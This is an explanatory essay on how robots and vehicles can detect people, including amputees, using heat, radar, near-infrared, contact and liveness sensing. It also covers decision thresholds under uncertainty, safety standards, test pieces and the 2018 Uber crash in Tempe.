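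## Can heat, heartbeat or skin settle the doubtful cases?

A sensor that responds to warmth, breathing or skin could detect a woman who has lost both legs, even if a camera system missed her because of her outline. Thermal cameras, radar and near-infrared light can do this from a distance, though radar works only if she keeps still for several seconds. The electrical sensors in some table saws work only on contact. None of these sensors responds only to humans, and each misses some people whom an ordinary camera would find easily.

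### Heat

Everything gives off infrared radiation, and warmer things give off more. A thermal camera turns this radiation into a picture, even in complete darkness, typically between 9 and 60 times a second. The power that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Bare skin at 33°C (306 K) therefore radiates more than a similar surface at 20°C (293 K) by a factor of

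(306 ÷ 293)⁴ ≈ 1.19

A difference of 19% is easy to detect. But if the wall behind a person also reaches 33°C on a hot day, the difference disappears, and if the wall is hotter still, the person appears cooler than the wall. Thick clothing also makes people harder to detect in cold places, because the outside of a padded coat is close to air temperature. A worker in a cold store with her hood up and her back to the robot may hardly show in the image.

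Most of the published tests involve cars. In Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report*, the testing company VSI Labs compared several 2024 cars with a research car that had a thermal camera among its sensors. All the cars braked for the test pedestrian by day, but only the research car passed every night test. Three of the others failed at least two night tests, according to *Thermal imaging helps vehicle makers comply with U.S. standards* (2024).

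Teledyne FLIR makes thermal cameras and worked with VSI Labs on the test, so a buyer would want an independent test. The result also came from a combination of sensors. *Examination of Pedestrian Detection Systems* (Linder, 2020) describes an earlier test for the same company, in which the research system used radar, an ordinary camera and a neural network as well as the thermal camera.

The pedestrian in these tests was a heated mannequin, so a car that passed the test had misidentified a warm object as a person. A running motor or a coat just taken off could also be warm enough to cause a false alarm. Animals are warm too, and Teledyne FLIR advertises the detection of large animals, which is useful to drivers. Software has to examine the shape of the warm patch to tell a person from a deer or a humanoid robot with hot motors.

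Training a detector on thermal pictures can bring back some of the problems of ordinary cameras. If the pictures show only people with two warm legs, the detector may give a low score to someone with a cool artificial leg. A robot could instead slow down for any patch near skin temperature that is at least as big as a face. That rule would protect the amputee, but the robot would also slow down for dogs and radiators.

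### Breathing and heartbeat

A person who sits perfectly still still moves her chest. Radar can measure this by sending out very short pulses and timing their echoes. If her chest is at an average distance d₀, its distance at time t is roughly

d(t) = d₀ + B sin(2πbt) + H sin(2πht)

where B is the size of the movement from breathing and b is the number of breaths per second, while H and h are the same for the heartbeat. Ordinary clothing doesn't hide the movement, according to *Experimental Study of Wireless Monitoring of Human Respiratory Movements*, and neither temperature nor a non-metal wall prevents detection. *Detection and Identification of Multiple Stationary Human Targets Via Bio-Radar* lists the search for survivors under earthquake rubble among its uses. So radar could find the worker in the padded coat, or a marine sitting quietly under a cardboard box.

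Engines and radiators don't breathe, which gives radar an advantage over thermal cameras, although a slowly swinging curtain might produce a similar rhythm. Pets are a harder problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Method for Distinguishing Humans and Animals in Vital Signs Monitoring*, recorded ten people, five dogs, five cats and five rabbits for 20 seconds at a time from about a metre away. In their sample recordings, a person took 21 breaths a minute and had 81 heartbeats, a dog took 18 breaths and had 99 heartbeats, and a cat took 18 breaths and had 111 heartbeats. All of these rates are possible for a human, so the rates alone couldn't settle the matter. The researchers instead used the strength of the movements:

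1. They removed the unchanging echoes from walls and furniture.
2. They compared the energy of the remaining signal with the average for people at that distance. If it was less than a tenth of the average, they classified the target as an animal.
3. They separated the breathing from the heartbeat and divided the energy of the first by the energy of the second. If the ratio was low, the target was an animal.

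The second step identified most of the cats and rabbits but not the dogs, some of which produced stronger signals than people. The third step separated dogs and cats from people much better. Wang and colleagues think this is because human lungs weigh about three times as much as the heart, while a dog's weigh only slightly more than its heart. A dog's heart also lies closer to its front ribs.

They didn't report an overall error rate, and their volunteers were healthy adults aged 22 to 35. The second step might classify a baby as an animal because a baby's chest is much smaller. To protect people, a robot could avoid this error by skipping the last two steps and keeping clear of anything that breathes, including pets.

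The robot's speed is a bigger obstacle. The researchers set the radar's range to 5 m. At 21 breaths a minute, one breath takes about 2.9 s. In that time, a robot approaching from 5 m away at 1.6 m/s would travel 4.6 m and be about 40 cm from the person. Its own movement would also swamp the signal, as would the person's if they were walking, because breathing moves the chest by only a few millimetres and a heartbeat by less. Wang and colleagues tested only calm, stationary targets, but point out that others have used leg movement to tell walking people from animals.

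This kind of radar is therefore most useful to a robot that has already stopped. If the robot finds a motionless figure on the floor, detecting breathing would rule out a mannequin or a corpse. But failing to detect breathing wouldn't show that a person was dead, because her breathing might be very shallow or a metal shelf might block the radar.

### Skin under near-infrared light

Near-infrared light has wavelengths just beyond red. Unlike the heat a thermal camera detects, it has to come from a lamp or the sun. Human skin contains a lot of water, which strongly absorbs some of these wavelengths. Scheer, Rohde and colleagues (2024) show in *Customizable Presentation Attack Detection for Improved Resilience of Biometric Applications* that light and dark skin reflect visible light very differently but become similar above about 900 nanometres. Most other materials have a different reflection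 pattern.

One method that they describe compares the reflection at 1,100 nm, R₁, with the reflection at 1,400 nm, R₂:

D = (R₁ − R₂) ÷ (R₁ + R₂)

Suppose a patch of skin reflects 50% of the light at 1,100 nm and 10% at 1,400 nm, so D is 0.67. Plastic that reflects 50% and 45% has a D of only 0.05. If the patch of skin is in shadow and receives half as much light at both wavelengths, both readings halve and D stays the same.

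A camera can also supply its own light. Steiner, Sporrer and colleagues (2016), in *Design of an Active Multispectral SWIR Camera System for Skin Detection*, put a ring of 90 small lamps around the lens. The lamps flash at four wavelengths in turn, and the camera takes another picture with the lamps off. Software subtracts this unlit picture from the others to remove the daylight. The team designed the system for distances of several metres.

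A project by the same university tried this with industrial robots, aiming to let a machine ignore its materials and its own arm but still react to a person in the same space. DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports in its summary *Safe Person Recognition at Industrial Robots with an Active NIR Camera System* that the prototype correctly classified 99.9974% of the pixels that showed skin. It also recognised 98.1% of a sample of pixels showing people. It could take 25 sets of pictures a second, so a robot moving at 1.6 m/s would travel 6.4 cm between sets.

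Neither percentage is a detection rate for people, because a hand covers many pixels and the system can find it even if it gets a few of them wrong. But errors can also cluster. The camera takes its pictures one after another, so a fast-moving hand is in a different place in each, and DGUV acknowledges that software couldn't always correct for this. The system also could only cover a smaller area than an ordinary camera can.

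The method doesn't work on gloved hands, because the camera receives light from the glove and not the hand. A welder in a mask, gloves and overalls may have no visible skin.

Near-infrared light easily distinguishes skin from warm machines because the method doesn't depend on temperature, but it distinguishes humans from animals less well. People who cut meat on band saws need a saw that stops for a hand but not for pork. According to DGUV's *Contactless detection of human skin by means of tissue oxygen saturation*, earlier infrared methods couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The researchers switched to visible and near-ultraviolet light, where melanin, the pigment in human skin, makes a clear difference. With enough training data, their classifier made fewer than one error in a million.

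That result applies to dead meat at close range. Living animals have melanin too, and fur hides most of their skin. The researchers' explanation also suggests that a manufacturer should test separately on people with albinism, who have little or no melanin.

### Electrical contact

Some table saws put a small electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood hardly affects it, but a human body can hold electric charge and draws off part of the signal. When the saw detects this change, it triggers a brake. The National Consumers League's *Table Saw Fact Sheet 2025* (2025) says the blade stops in under 5 milliseconds and claims that this reduces a would-be amputation to a minor cut. The League is campaigning to make the technology compulsory.

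CPSC (2023), the American regulator for consumer products, describes a proposed rule that was more exact and would have limited the cut to 3.5 mm when a test probe moved into the spinning blade at 1 m/s. At that speed the probe travels 3.5 mm in 3.5 milliseconds, so a blade that took the full 5 milliseconds to stop might cut too deep unless it also dropped out of the way. CPSC has since withdrawn the proposal, as Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports, but saws with the brake are still on sale.

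A hot dog is the usual stand-in for a finger, according to Fine Homebuilding's *CPSC Proposes New Safety Rule for Tablesaws* (2017). The saw stops because a hot dog's electrical properties are close enough to a finger's, so this method can't separate humans from animals. Metal or very wet wood can also stop the saw. Each false alarm ruins the blade and means replacing the brake, which is a reasonable tradeoff for a saw because the same mechanism protects fingers.

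A glove delays detection until the blade has cut through to the skin. A plastic prosthetic hand may never trigger the brake, though a metal one might.

### What would rescue the amputee?

The table shows how each sensor would respond to a woman with an artificial arm, and to the arm by itself.

| Sensor | The woman | Her artificial arm | What else it may respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | detects her warm head and trunk | usually close to room temperature | animals, motors, heated mannequins |
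| Breathing radar | detects her chest if she keeps still | no breathing to detect | dogs, cats |
| Near-infrared camera | detects her face or other hand if bare | plastic or metal, not skin | possibly meat and bare animal skin |
| Electrical contact | detects bare skin that touches it | plastic may give no signal | meat, metal, wet wood |

All four could detect her without counting her limbs, but none would reliably recognise the arm as part of a person, because it isn't alive. If her artificial hand were resting on a workbench that a robot was clearing, a gripper with a skin sensor might classify the hand as a tool, grab it and pull, which could injure her shoulder. The robot needs to treat anything attached to a person as part of that person, so it has to find the rest of her first. The same precaution would protect a worker wearing thick gloves.

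### Liveness detection

A liveness check has to tell a living face or finger from a photograph, a mask or a rubber copy. An active check requires the person to do something, such as turn her head, while a passive one only analyses the pictures. Some fingerprint scanners and face-recognition devices check for liveness by detecting skin with near-infrared light.

Here, rejecting a real person is a miss, and accepting a photograph is a false alarm. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 passive algorithms for the US standards institute NIST, using pictures of about 20,000 attempts at deception and 21,000 genuine ones. They set each algorithm to reject 1% of the genuine pictures. The best algorithm for each kind of impersonation accepted between 0% and 13% of the fakes, depending on the kind, and no algorithm was best against every kind.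 Photographs were harder to detect when the picture was cropped so closely that it didn't show their edges or the hands holding them.

In a newer test for the US Department of Homeland Security, only one of 12 passive systems met the required standard for stopping fakes, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system accepted 1.7% of fakes, rejected under 0.5% of real users and took 2.3 s. One active system accepted 3.3% of fakes, rejected 4.8% of real users and took 23 s on average. Paravision, which makes the successful passive system, says the department found that some active systems had higher error rates among older users.

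These figures are useful if a supervisor approves orders by looking into her phone. Even the 1.7% system needs a limit on attempts, because an attacker who made 40 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of success (1 − 0.983⁴⁰).

These results are very weak evidence of whether a robot in the open would recognise somebody as human. The people in the NIST pictures cooperated, faced a fixed camera and kept neutral expressions. A pedestrian may be looking the other way, and a 23-second check is far too slow for a moving robot.

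An algorithm can even score well in the NIST tests and be bad at recognising humans. One of the tasks was to detect people who were hiding their identity, and Ngan and colleagues counted ordinary surgical masks as a form of deception. Two algorithms detected every mask. A robot that used either one to decide who was human would miss the masked staff in an operating theatre.

### Acting before contact

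A warehouse robot moving at a brisk walking pace needs to detect a stationary person from about 2.1 m away to stop in time. A thermal camera can do this easily, and so can a near-infrared camera with a range of several metres, if some skin is showing. Scheer and colleagues built small near-infrared sensors that work at 20 to 30 cm. With the same reaction time and brakes, a robot that first detected someone at 30 cm would have to be moving at about 0.4 m/s or less to stop in time.

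That range is more useful on a fixed machine. Scheer and colleagues describe an earlier table-saw guard that blocks the blade when skin comes near. DGUV describes another saw that uses an ordinary camera and lowers its blade when software recognises an approaching hand. Both can prevent a cut altogether, whereas the electrical saw has to touch the finger first. But the electrical saw doesn't depend on what the hand looks like, so it would still protect a man with missing fingers if the camera software didn't recognise his hand.

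Contact sensing can only limit the injury, and it works much better for a saw than for a heavy robot. A brake can stop a light blade in milliseconds. The warehouse robot travels another 1.28 m before stopping, even if it starts braking the instant it touches somebody. An arm moving at 0.1 m/s with the same braking would stop within 5 mm, so contact sensing is better suited to a slow machine that has to work within reach of people.

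## What should a robot do when it is not sure?

A robot that isn't sure whether something is human should keep clear of it, but shouldn't carry out a dangerous order from it. The two cases differ because the mistakes have different consequences. Most industrial machines don't need to tell the difference between humans and other things, because they slow down or stop for anything in their way. This protects people a camera would miss, but it can leave robots stuck in aisles, and it is no use to a robot that has to rescue somebody.

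### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a robot's sensors give a probability p that the thing ahead is human. If the robot treats it as human, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and this false alarm costs C_false. If the robot treats it as an object, it is wrong with probability p, and this miss costs C_miss. Treating the thing as human has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

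which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and hitting a person does 10,000. The threshold probability is then 1 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.0001, so the robot should stop even for a one in 5,000 chance that the thing is human. When the robot is ordered to unlock a loading door, a false alarm means obeying an impostor. If that does 1,000 units of harm and ignoring a real person does 10, the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 1,010, or about 0.99.

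One classifier therefore needs two thresholds, a low one for protecting a possible person and a higher one for obeying them. If a voice behind some boxes asks the robot to unlock a door, and there is a 60% chance that the voice is a person's, the robot should keep clear of the boxes and leave the door locked. With a single threshold of 0.5, it would obey that voice and also drive at a figure that had a one in three chance of being a person.

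Other decisions need thresholds of their own. The costs in this table are invented too.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Treat as human above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for something in the way | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Call an ambulance for a motionless figure | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a tote when told to | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Unlock a loading door when told to | 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 |

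For orders, p should be the probability that the speaker is a person entitled to give the order, since a human speaker could be a burglar. A signed order might make a robot 99% sure of that, but conversation can't, because even the best language models picked out the human in only about three out of four pairs of transcripts.

People will disagree about how bad each mistake is, but the threshold for stopping stays very low for any plausible figure. If hitting a person is only 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is still about 0.001. The choice of figure matters more in practice for the loading door. If the harm of obeying an impostor is set at 100 instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.91, and the robot should accept nine times as much doubt.

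A detector's confidence score isn't necessarily a probability. A score of 0.0001 for "human" is useful here only if no more than about one in 10,000 of the things that get it are human. To be 95% confident of that, a tester would have to check about 30,000 such things and find no people among them, then repeat the test for groups of people the detector often misses. So it would be unwise for a robot to drive at something just because a camera-based detector gave it a very low score.

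This is the argument for a protective default, under which a robot treats anything as human unless it has good evidence that it isn't. The robot might treat a shelf as non-human because it is bolted to the floor, appears on the robot's map and has the expected shape. It would treat a heap of cloth that wasn't there yesterday as human, even if the heap looked little like a person.

A robot also has gentler options than stopping, such as slowing down. Suppose that slowing down carries a penalty of 0.1 if nobody is there, and that hitting a person at the lower speed carries a penalty of 100 instead of 10,000. By the same comparison of expected penalties, the robot should slow down when p is above about 0.00001 and stop only when p is above about 0.009. Slowing down also gives the robot time to look again from a different angle.

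### What a second sensor adds

Suppose that tags fail for 2% of a warehouse's staff, perhaps because the battery is flat or the tag is in a locker, and that the robot's cameras miss 0.5% of people. If the failures are independent, the robot fails to detect a member of staff with probability

0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. A visitor without a tag gets no benefit from the tag system, so the robot misses one visitor in 200. If the visitor belongs to a group that the cameras miss 20% of the time, it misses one in five. The second sensor makes the staff much safer and does nothing for the people who were already in the most danger.

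The figure for staff may also be too optimistic, because tags and cameras may fail for the same reason. If a worker crawls behind a steel cabinet, it could block the camera's view of her and weaken her tag's signal. If the cameras miss 20% of the people whose tags have failed, the robot misses one member of staff in 250, which is 40 times as many.

The calculation assumes that the robot slows down if either sensor detects a person, which increases false alarms. If each sensor independently gives a false alarm in 3% of empty aisles, the robot slows down in nearly 6% of them. Before obeying a dangerous order, the robot should instead require two kinds of evidence, such as a signed message and a fresh approval on the supervisor's phone. An impostor then has to defeat both checks, but a failure of either one locks out the real supervisor.

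### How machine safety avoids the question

A safety laser scanner can protect people without identifying them. SICK, which makes these scanners, describes how they work in *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle*. The scanner sends out a pulse of light and times its return. An echo that returns after 20 billionths of a second comes from an object 3 m away. A rotating mirror sends the pulses around the vehicle. The vehicle slows down or stops if a person, a part of a body or an unexpected obstacle enters the protective field, an area that engineers have set around the vehicle.

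The protective field has to be longer at higher speeds. A manual from SICK bases its examples on the vehicle's speed alone, assuming that a person recognises the danger and stands still. A toddler or a deaf worker with her back to the vehicle might not. With the same reaction time and brakes as in the earlier examples, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s needs about 0.4 m to stop. Somebody walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m in the second it takes to stop, so the robot has to react when she is about 2 m away. If the robot were also moving at 1.6 m/s, it would have to react when she was 5.4 m away.

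The current standard for industrial robot cells, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), includes this approach. It incorporates an earlier specification for robots that share a space with people. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, the standard covers speed and separation monitoring, power and force limiting, and hand-guided control, in which a person moves the robot directly.

The standard's annex on separation distances is binding, while its annex of contact limits is for guidance. The standard does not use the term "collaborative robot" because the whole application has to be safe, and even a gentle arm is unsafe to bump into if it is holding a knife. The companion standard for robots now puts very weak robots in a class with lighter requirements for their control systems. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that this companion standard also adds a test of the maximum force such a robot can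 exert.

These rules depend on controlling who is present. ISO 10218-2 covers workplaces that keep the public out and admit only working adults. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, doesn't apply to trucks for public zones or public roads (ISO, 2023). A draft revision was open for comment until September 2026 (ISO, 2026), and its text, as published by the British standards body BSI, excludes any space that people can enter without training, instruction or awareness. The draft also leaves out domestic animals because nobody expects them in a factory, although a blind worker might bring a guide dog.

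A truck's permitted speed depends partly on the space around it and on whether it actively detects people in its direction of travel, as a table from TÜV Rheinland (2021) shows for the previous edition. The detection has to meet "PL d", the second-highest of five reliability grades for safety controls. This grade limits how often the equipment may fail dangerously, but it doesn't measure how often working equipment misses a person with an unusual shape.

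Even a perfect scanner can't protect someone who steps out too late for the vehicle to stop, and in 2012 the American truck standard made an exception for this case. *Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods* (Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) tested it by moving test pieces across the path of a driverless vehicle, inside its stopping distance. In emergency mode the vehicle coasted to a halt, because it had no mechanical brake, and it always ended up beyond the test piece's path. Controlled braking stopped it sooner. A robot that could tell a worker beside the aisle from a shelf could reduce this danger by slowing down before the worker moved, and it would have no reason to slow down for the shelf.

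### What the test cylinders stand for

Engineers use simple shapes in place of people to test a truck's detection. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* describes the test pieces in ISO 3691-4 as two dark cylinders, one for a standing person and one for a person lying down, that reflect only 2% to 6% of the light. This makes the test harder because a scanner receives a weaker echo. According to ASTM (2022), the American standard has similar black pieces for a standing leg and a lying torso, and also uses flat objects. In the tests by Bostelman and colleagues, the upright cylinder was 70 mm across and 400 mm tall.

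A cylinder is a reasonable stand-in for a person because a scanner near the floor detects little of someone standing except the lower legs. The scanner must also be low enough to detect people on the floor, and SICK gives 200 mm as the maximum height for this. But the test pieces still reflect assumptions about who will be there. Bostelman, Hong and Eastman report in *Safety and Performance Standard Developments for Automated Guided Vehicles* that the committee responsible for the American standard has considered adding a human-shaped test piece.

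A scanner could miss a running blade, which is a curved strip of carbon fibre, usually several centimetres wide and roughly a centimetre thick. According to SICK's manual, a resolution of 70 mm is enough to detect people from a moving vehicle, meaning that the scanner reliably detects objects at least that wide. A blade may be nearly 70 mm wide from the front but far narrower from the side. If the scanner's pulses are half a degree apart, they are 1.8 cm apart at a distance of 2.1 m, so a blade seen from the side could fall between two of them. Later pulses might hit it as the robot moved closer, but by then the robot might not have room to stop.

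The blade's colour probably matters less. The cylinders used to test scanners reflect only 1.6% to 2.0% of light, according to *Safety Scanner calibration* by Acktar, which makes test surfaces. That is darker than most things people wear. Gloss could be a bigger problem, because a shiny curved surface may reflect the pulse away from the scanner.

A scanner would probably detect a blade from the front, but less certainly from the side. Passing the cylinder test doesn't show that a scanner will detect a blade from every side, because a cylinder, unlike a blade, has the same width from every direction. Someone with one blade usually has another leg that the scanner can detect, but someone with two may not. A manufacturer could check this cheaply by standing a blade on the floor and driving the robot at it from several angles.

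A truck's scanner has to stop the truck for its test cylinder, but a camera system that looks specifically for people needs a different test. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) sets one for systems that warn the drivers of construction and farm machines. The system must never classify a cylinder 80 to 100 cm tall as a person. The cylinder stands in at least ten positions, once covered in the colour of a high-visibility vest and once without it.

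The same German test has a person stand or kneel in at least 20 positions, with and without a vest and helmet, and then partly hidden in at least ten more. The system must detect the person every time. But the test person must be between 1.5 and 1.9 m tall, which excludes most children and some adults, and the test doesn't require anyone to lie down or sit in a wheelchair. The number of trials is also small. A detector that missed the person in one trial out of 50 would still pass 40 independent trials about 45% of the time.

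### Can a humanoid robot simply stop?

Neither industrial standard fits a walking humanoid well. ISO 10218-2 does not cover the mobility of robots on mobile platforms, and ISO 3691-4 is for industrial trucks. A truck can usually make itself safe by cutting power to its wheels and braking, but a humanoid that cuts power to its legs falls over.

In 2025 an ISO committee was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively to stay upright. Until such a standard is in force, manufacturers have to combine requirements from standards for other machines and decide for themselves how to handle the risk of a robot falling.

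Falling complicates the two usual protections, which are keeping a distance from people and limiting the robot's force. A humanoid 1.7 m tall can land on somebody about 1.7 m away, so the separation distance has to allow for its height as well as its speed. Limiting the force of its motors doesn't limit how hard it lands. It could crouch before switching off, but that takes time and power, which it might not have after a fault.

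### The crash in Tempe

A robot moving at walking pace can reasonably stop for almost anything. A car can't brake for every object near the road, so its software has to predict which ones will move into its path, and those predictions may depend on how it classifies them.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never classified her as a pedestrian, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

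| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | none, though she was partly in the car's lane |
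| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The changing labels delayed the response in two ways. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. It also based its predictions on the label, predicting that an object labelled "vehicle" would follow its lane and that one labelled "other" would stay still. Software that extended a line through her successive positions, without using the labels, would probably have predicted the collision earlier.

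The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, braking could no longer prevent the crash. The software wasn't designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.

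The car was travelling at about 20 m/s. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at full speed. If the software had started braking when it first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped about 10 m short of her.

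The crash had other causes besides the wrong labels. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that the operator wasn't watching the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also blamed other factors, including Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had switched off the car's original emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing it.

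When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had changed several of these features. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian away from a crossing might walk across the road. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked hard even when this could only soften the impact. The car's original emergency braking stayed on, a second employee rode in the car, and Uber limited its tests to 25 mph.

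Uber simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian from about 88 m away and braked in time. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on a case its engineers had already studied. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, though only at the new, lower speed. Keeping an object's history is probably the most useful change for other robots, because it helps even when the label is wrong.

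### What caution costs

Uber's delay shows that false alarms can eventually make a machine more dangerous by giving people a reason to weaken its protections. The same could happen in a warehouse. A robot that passes 1,000 objects in a shift and loses five seconds at each loses 83 minutes in total. A manager might then shrink the protective field, or workers might learn to ignore the robot's warnings.

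Some stops happen because of how a sensor works. When Bostelman and colleagues put a shiny plate in front of their vehicle, it repeatedly stopped and started because strong reflections made the plate seem closer than it was. Standards require such sensors to shut down when a highly reflective surface blinds them, which is safe but could leave a robot stuck in front of a polished metal door.

Narrow aisles are a more basic problem, because the shelves fall inside the protective field. *Vehicle Protection at Transfer and Bottleneck Points*, by the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, explains that a vehicle has to switch off its safety sensors in some narrow aisles, at gates and where it transfers loads, because they would otherwise stop it. The standards require a reliable check that the vehicle is at one of these points. But this check doesn't show whether someone is in the aisle, so the warehouse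 needs another way to keep people out or detect them.

Engineers may also leave part of a space unmonitored to prevent false alarms. DGUV gives the example of a sensor that monitors the area around an industrial robot from above. Its detection zone shouldn't reach the floor, or the sensor might detect the floor as an obstacle. But if the gap is more than 200 mm, somebody could get under the zone undetected.

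A sudden stop can hurt someone, for example if a load slides off or a vehicle behind can't brake in time. The robot should therefore start slowing down while it is still uncertain, so that it has less need to brake hard later.

### Which tasks still need identification?

A robot needs to identify people, or have someone identify them for it, whenever stopping isn't enough. The clearest case is taking orders, because a robot that keeps clear of a speaker must still decide whether to obey.

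A robot also needs to identify people when its task involves touching them. To help somebody out of bed, it has to distinguish her arm from the blanket, and limiting its force doesn't help it work out where to put its hands. A robot clearing a workbench can safely leave anything it is unsure about where it is, but a care robot can't help anybody that way.

Rescue is the clearest case in which a threshold isn't enough. Suppose a robot in a burning storeroom has time to drag out only one of two bundles. One has a 30% chance of being a person, and the other has a 0.1% chance. Both are far above the threshold for protection, so under the protective default the robot treats both as human and has no reason to choose between them. If they are equally easy to reach, it should take the first. The robot therefore has to keep the probabilities and compare them. It would have to do the same if its brakes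 failed and it had to steer into one of two things.

The cameras' unequal error rates matter again when a robot compares probabilities. If a detector gives lower scores to people with missing limbs, a robot that goes to the highest score first will tend to reach them last. A low threshold for stopping can hide this problem in ordinary use, because the robot stops for everyone. Testers therefore need to check how a rescue robot ranks people as well as whether it detects them. Where there is a working connection, an operator watching through the robot's camera could correct the order.
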